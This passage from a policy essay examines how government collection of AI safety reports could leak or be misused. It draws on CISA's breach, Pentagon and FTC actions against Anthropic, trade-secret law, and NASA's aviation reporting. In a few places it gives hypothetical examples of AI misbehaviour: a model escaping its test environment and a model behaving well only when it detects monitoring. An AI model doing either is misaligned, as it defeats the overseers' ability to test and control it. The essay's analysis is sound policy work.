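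CISA had encrypted the records and says it found no evidence that anyone copied data. According to a notice to Congress that Senator Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers, however, the system was so old that CISA could see little of what had happened inside it, and the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system also held copies of the encryption keys, though CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. The records covered 506,191 people. CISA could not warn them directly because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked the facilities to notify them.

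Congress had let the program's legal authority lapse in July 2023. Six months later the government still held the files, although nobody had to send new ones. The government could likewise still hold AI reports after the law requiring them lapses. Companies' answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 survey remained sensitive after Trump revoked the order behind it.

The agency responsible for protecting civilian federal networks failed to keep an intruder out of its own system and could not establish afterwards what the intruder had seen. One breach with no proven theft is too little evidence to estimate how likely another is. In 2023, Chinese hackers also got into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. A year later, her department proposed in the Federal Register that AI companies send their quarterly notices of planned training runs by email.

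### What a similar breach of AI reports would expose

The same proposal called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Companies would have reported their training plans, their security measures, and any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Kolt and colleagues suggest more detailed reports that would list a developer's hardware, software components, cloud providers and data center locations, along with known vulnerabilities and the developer's reasons for using the products anyway. If a developer reported that it keeps copies of its weights at three sites, and that one of them runs software with a known flaw because replacing it would interrupt training, an attacker who read the report would know which site to try.

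A competitor who read the file could learn the developer's training methods and release plans, and a criminal could learn which model gave the most useful answers about pathogens and which jailbreak had worked on it.

A breach of the reports would not expose model weights, and some reports, such as New York's register of names, owners and contacts, would reveal very little. Summaries of risk from internal use would reveal more, and complete test records more still. The records that would help a licensing agency most are often the ones a thief would most want. They would also be stored in one place, so a single break-in could expose nearly the whole industry, whereas a spy now has to break into each company separately.

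A regulator can reduce the damage from a leak or misuse by holding less information. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers send information on dangerous capabilities to only some agencies. Officials could also read network diagrams and test transcripts at the company's offices and take away only scores and dates. The company would have to preserve the originals, because an agency that later writes a licensing test will want to compare several years of results.

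### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials can also use their power over a company for purposes that have little to do with safety. Critics of reporting point to two events in 2026, neither of which arose from a reporting law: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and the Federal Trade Commission's demands for information from AI companies.

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military on terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department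 ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars because of the decision, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

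In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27, finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

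On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 procurement law whose definition of risk covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person need not intend harm, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

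The rulings can coexist because the statutes define risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the courts settle the matter, critics can fairly cite Lin's finding of retaliation, but they can't treat it as final.

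The Pentagon memorandum behind the decision cited Anthropic's ability to change its models' safeguards and weights. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon thus treated a question about how a customer was using the model as a reason to distrust the supplier, which is a warning for anyone designing a reporting law.

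Safety reports would contain much more material of this kind. Anthropic denied having any remote "kill switch", and the majority relied instead on the company's power to shape each new version through training. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have shutdown controls. Under the majority's reading, a developer that told one department about those controls might give another department a reason to exclude it.

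A company also cannot count on quick relief. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission used an ordinary investigative power, the subpoena, to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026 and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned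 that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The commission may investigate whether companies misled their customers about safety, and an investigation alone is not evidence of an improper motive. Still, its demands weaken the argument that defeating a reporting bill keeps a company's records from the government, because officials with subpoena power can get much of the same information anyway.

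A reporting duty would still make such investigations easier. If the commission learned that a developer had filed an incident report on a certain date, it could demand the developer's own copy and related emails. A promise that the receiving agency will keep its copy confidential usually doesn't protect documents in the company's files.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about secret favoritism. It imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release, perhaps one his family has invested in, or officials giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. Both cases are hypothetical, but confidential reports would make real ones hard to detect. If officials refused one model and cleared another, outsiders could not compare the test results to see whether the difference was justified.

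### When one company's data helps another

The government can also harm a company by using its secrets to help a rival. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data on which it had spent more than $23.6 million. A 1978 law let the agency rely on that data when another company applied to sell a similar product, which spared the second company much of the testing. The law also let the agency disclose some of the data to the public.

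The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company filed:

- Before October 1972, the law promised nothing about confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, and the government would owe compensation.
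- After that, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that filed anyway had accepted those terms.

An AI regulator could face the same situation. Suppose a developer spends $40 million proving that a filter stops beginners from getting help with pathogens, and the regulator accepts those results as evidence that a competitor's similar filter works. The public benefits because a good safeguard spreads and nobody repeats expensive tests. But the first developer loses part of its advantage and has less reason to pay for the next study. The 1978 pesticide law offered a compromise. A company that filed data on a new active ingredient had exclusive use of that data for ten years. For a further period after that, a rival could rely on the data by offering to pay.

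Under *Monsanto*, if Congress promised in 2027 to keep AI test data from competitors and repealed the promise in 2030, companies might be owed compensation for the use of data they had filed in between, though they probably couldn't stop the government from using it. A government also can't attach any terms it likes to the right to sell a product. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

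The decision doesn't help a company that worries its own report will be used against it. An agency that uses a developer's test results to restrict that developer's model has not disclosed a trade secret to anyone else.

### What confidentiality laws leave out

Most of the other legal protections have the same gap, because they limit who may see a report but contain few rules on how the recipient may use it.

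An official who willfully breaks the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule, which covers the 2024 survey, faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. But officials could have acted on the reports without disclosing them. The Commerce Department planned to use them to judge whether the government needed to act, and the bureau that would have received them also administers export controls. Its officials could have read about a model's hacking capabilities and then restricted the model, as the department did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

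The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from its public disclosure requirements. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A separate exemption applies when another statute requires secrecy. Neither exemption stops one agency from passing a company's report to another. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, which a statute or valid regulation can supply.

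These exemptions also make misuse harder to discover. The government's refusal to release its 2026 messages about trusted partners may protect the customers named in them, but it prevents anyone from checking whether officials treated those customers fairly. Congress could require a record of every official who opens a report and have an inspector general examine that record. It could also require the agency holding the reports to tell a company when another agency asks for its file.

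The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by limiting how governments can use what companies share. Companies can voluntarily give the government technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. The act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the information from public records laws. Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, but they may use it to inform cybersecurity rules for information systems and to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm.

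The act was temporary, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the fall of 2025 before reviving it for a short period. Its protections still cover information that companies shared while it was in force. Any AI law with an expiry date would need the same provision.

### How a purpose limit conflicts with licensing

A purpose limit is a rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another. An AI developer will describe a model's failures more fully if it knows that such a rule prevents officials from using the description to deny the model a license. But supporters of reporting want the information partly so that officials can decide which models need controls, and a limit strong enough to reassure companies could forbid that use.

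Suppose a developer reports that a model escaped from its test environment, and later applies for a license to release the model. How officials may use the report depends on how Congress words the limit on its use.

| Limit on use | Can officials use the report to write a general test? | Can they cite it to refuse this license? | Likely effect on candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Companies have the most reason to say little |
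| They may not rely on the report alone | Yes | Only with separately obtained evidence | Some protection |
| They may use it for rules but not against the company | Yes | No | Strong protection |
| They may not use it for any regulation | No | No | Strongest protection, with little benefit to a licensing agency |

The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure resembles the second row. It generally bars governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to regulate that company, but they can still act on what they learn elsewhere. The 2015 act resembles the third row.

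The limit in the third row leaves a workable path to licensing. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model behaved well only when it detected monitoring. The agency writes a new test with hidden monitoring and requires it of every applicant. In September the developer applies for a license and fails the test, and the agency refuses the license based on that result, without citing the March report. The developer can foresee this, so it still has some reason not to report. But its competitors have to take the same test, and a better model could pass it.

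This path is too slow when a model is already dangerous. Congress would need an exception that let officials act on a report of imminent harm, as the 2015 act allows. But companies have the strongest reasons to hide the incidents such an exception would cover. A narrow exception that used the FRONTIER Act's legal test for an emergency order would keep companies more candid than one for "national security", which an official could stretch to cover almost any report about hacking.

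### When concealment is cheaper than reporting

*Illustration, with invented figures.* A developer discovers a serious failure in a model it plans to release. If it reports the failure, there is a 20% chance that officials delay the release, which would cost the company $500 million. The expected cost of reporting is

0.20 × $500 million = $100 million.

The fine for concealment is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under New York's law. Even if officials were certain to discover it, a company facing only the fine would expect to save $99 million by staying silent.

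More generally, let p be the chance that a report leads to a delay, D the cost of the delay, d the chance that officials detect concealment, F the fine, and L any further loss that detection brings. Concealment is cheaper when

d × (F + L) < p × D.

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain detection; $1 million fine | $100 million | $1 million | Conceal |
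| 25% detection; $500 million fine | $100 million | $125 million | Report |
| 10% detection; $1 million fine and a certain delay | $100 million | $50.1 million | Conceal |
| 25% detection; $1 million fine and a certain delay | $100 million | $125.25 million | Report |
| Partial immunity cuts the chance of delay after a report to 2%; 10% detection; $1 million fine and a certain delay | $10 million | $50.1 million | Report |

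Better detection helps little if the only penalty is a small fine, but it matters a great deal if officials will also hold back the model of any company they catch. Inspections, audits or whistleblowers could improve detection. If 50 employees know about a failure and each has an independent 1% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. Protecting them from being fired could raise that chance considerably, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't include this protection.

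That bill would instead raise the fine to as much as $1 million a day for each violation. With a 25% chance of detection and no further loss, a violation would have to last 400 days before the expected fine matched the $100 million cost of reporting. A company that expected to release the model and fix the problem within two months would risk only $60 million, or $15 million given the chance of detection. Kolt and colleagues propose another way to make failing to report expensive, in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith.

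Immunity encourages honest reporting by making it less likely that a report will delay a model. In 100 cases like this one, officials would delay two models after honest reports instead of 20, and would let the other 18 go on sale despite knowing about their failures. This is worthwhile if most of those delays would have been mistakes, but not if several of the 18 models were dangerous.

Real companies also care about reputation, lawsuits and their own safety, and executives may refuse to lie even when lying would benefit the company. Kolt and colleagues warned of an incentive to run fewer tests, and higher fines for concealment could strengthen it unless the law requires particular tests.

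### How pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports.

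NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System separates the account of a mistake from the person who made it:

1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what happened, with contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Analysts read the report and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing.
4. It removes other identifying details and adds the account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, it alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

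An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the program doesn't cover. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The agency can still learn of the violation from radar or a witness and put it on the pilot's record. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

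NASA's aviation reporting system is good evidence that confidential reporting and licensing can exist in the same industry, since pilots need licenses and airlines need certificates. The FAA bases those licensing decisions on tests, inspections and applications, not on NASA's reports, which it uses to find hazards it had overlooked.

Anonymity is much harder to preserve in frontier AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but the United States has only a handful of frontier developers. An account of 700 agents attacking another company's servers would identify OpenAI even if the report didn't name it. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may recognize a developer from its tests alone. They would give trusted government bodies the names and use anonymous versions mainly for other developers and outside experts. If NASA's method removed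 enough detail to hide the company, it might also remove what made the report useful.

Anonymity would protect companies poorly, so the law would need to limit how the government uses their reports. NASA's system may work better for individual employees than for companies. A large developer has thousands of employees, so officials reading about a skipped test often couldn't tell who reported it. But the employer might guess if only six people worked on the test, so the employee would still need protection from retaliation.

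The recipient of the reports would also have to be independent of the licensing agency. CAISI has the technical staff, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls and would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. A body with no power over developers would be more credible, provided its staff could understand the reports.

Aviation's confidential reporting system excludes accidents, which airlines must report separately to investigators. An AI law could do the same by protecting reports of near misses while requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the regulator under their own names. Developers would have to report these incidents to the regulator even if they had already filed with the neutral body. Otherwise, companies would send their worst incidents only to that body to keep them out of a licensing decision.
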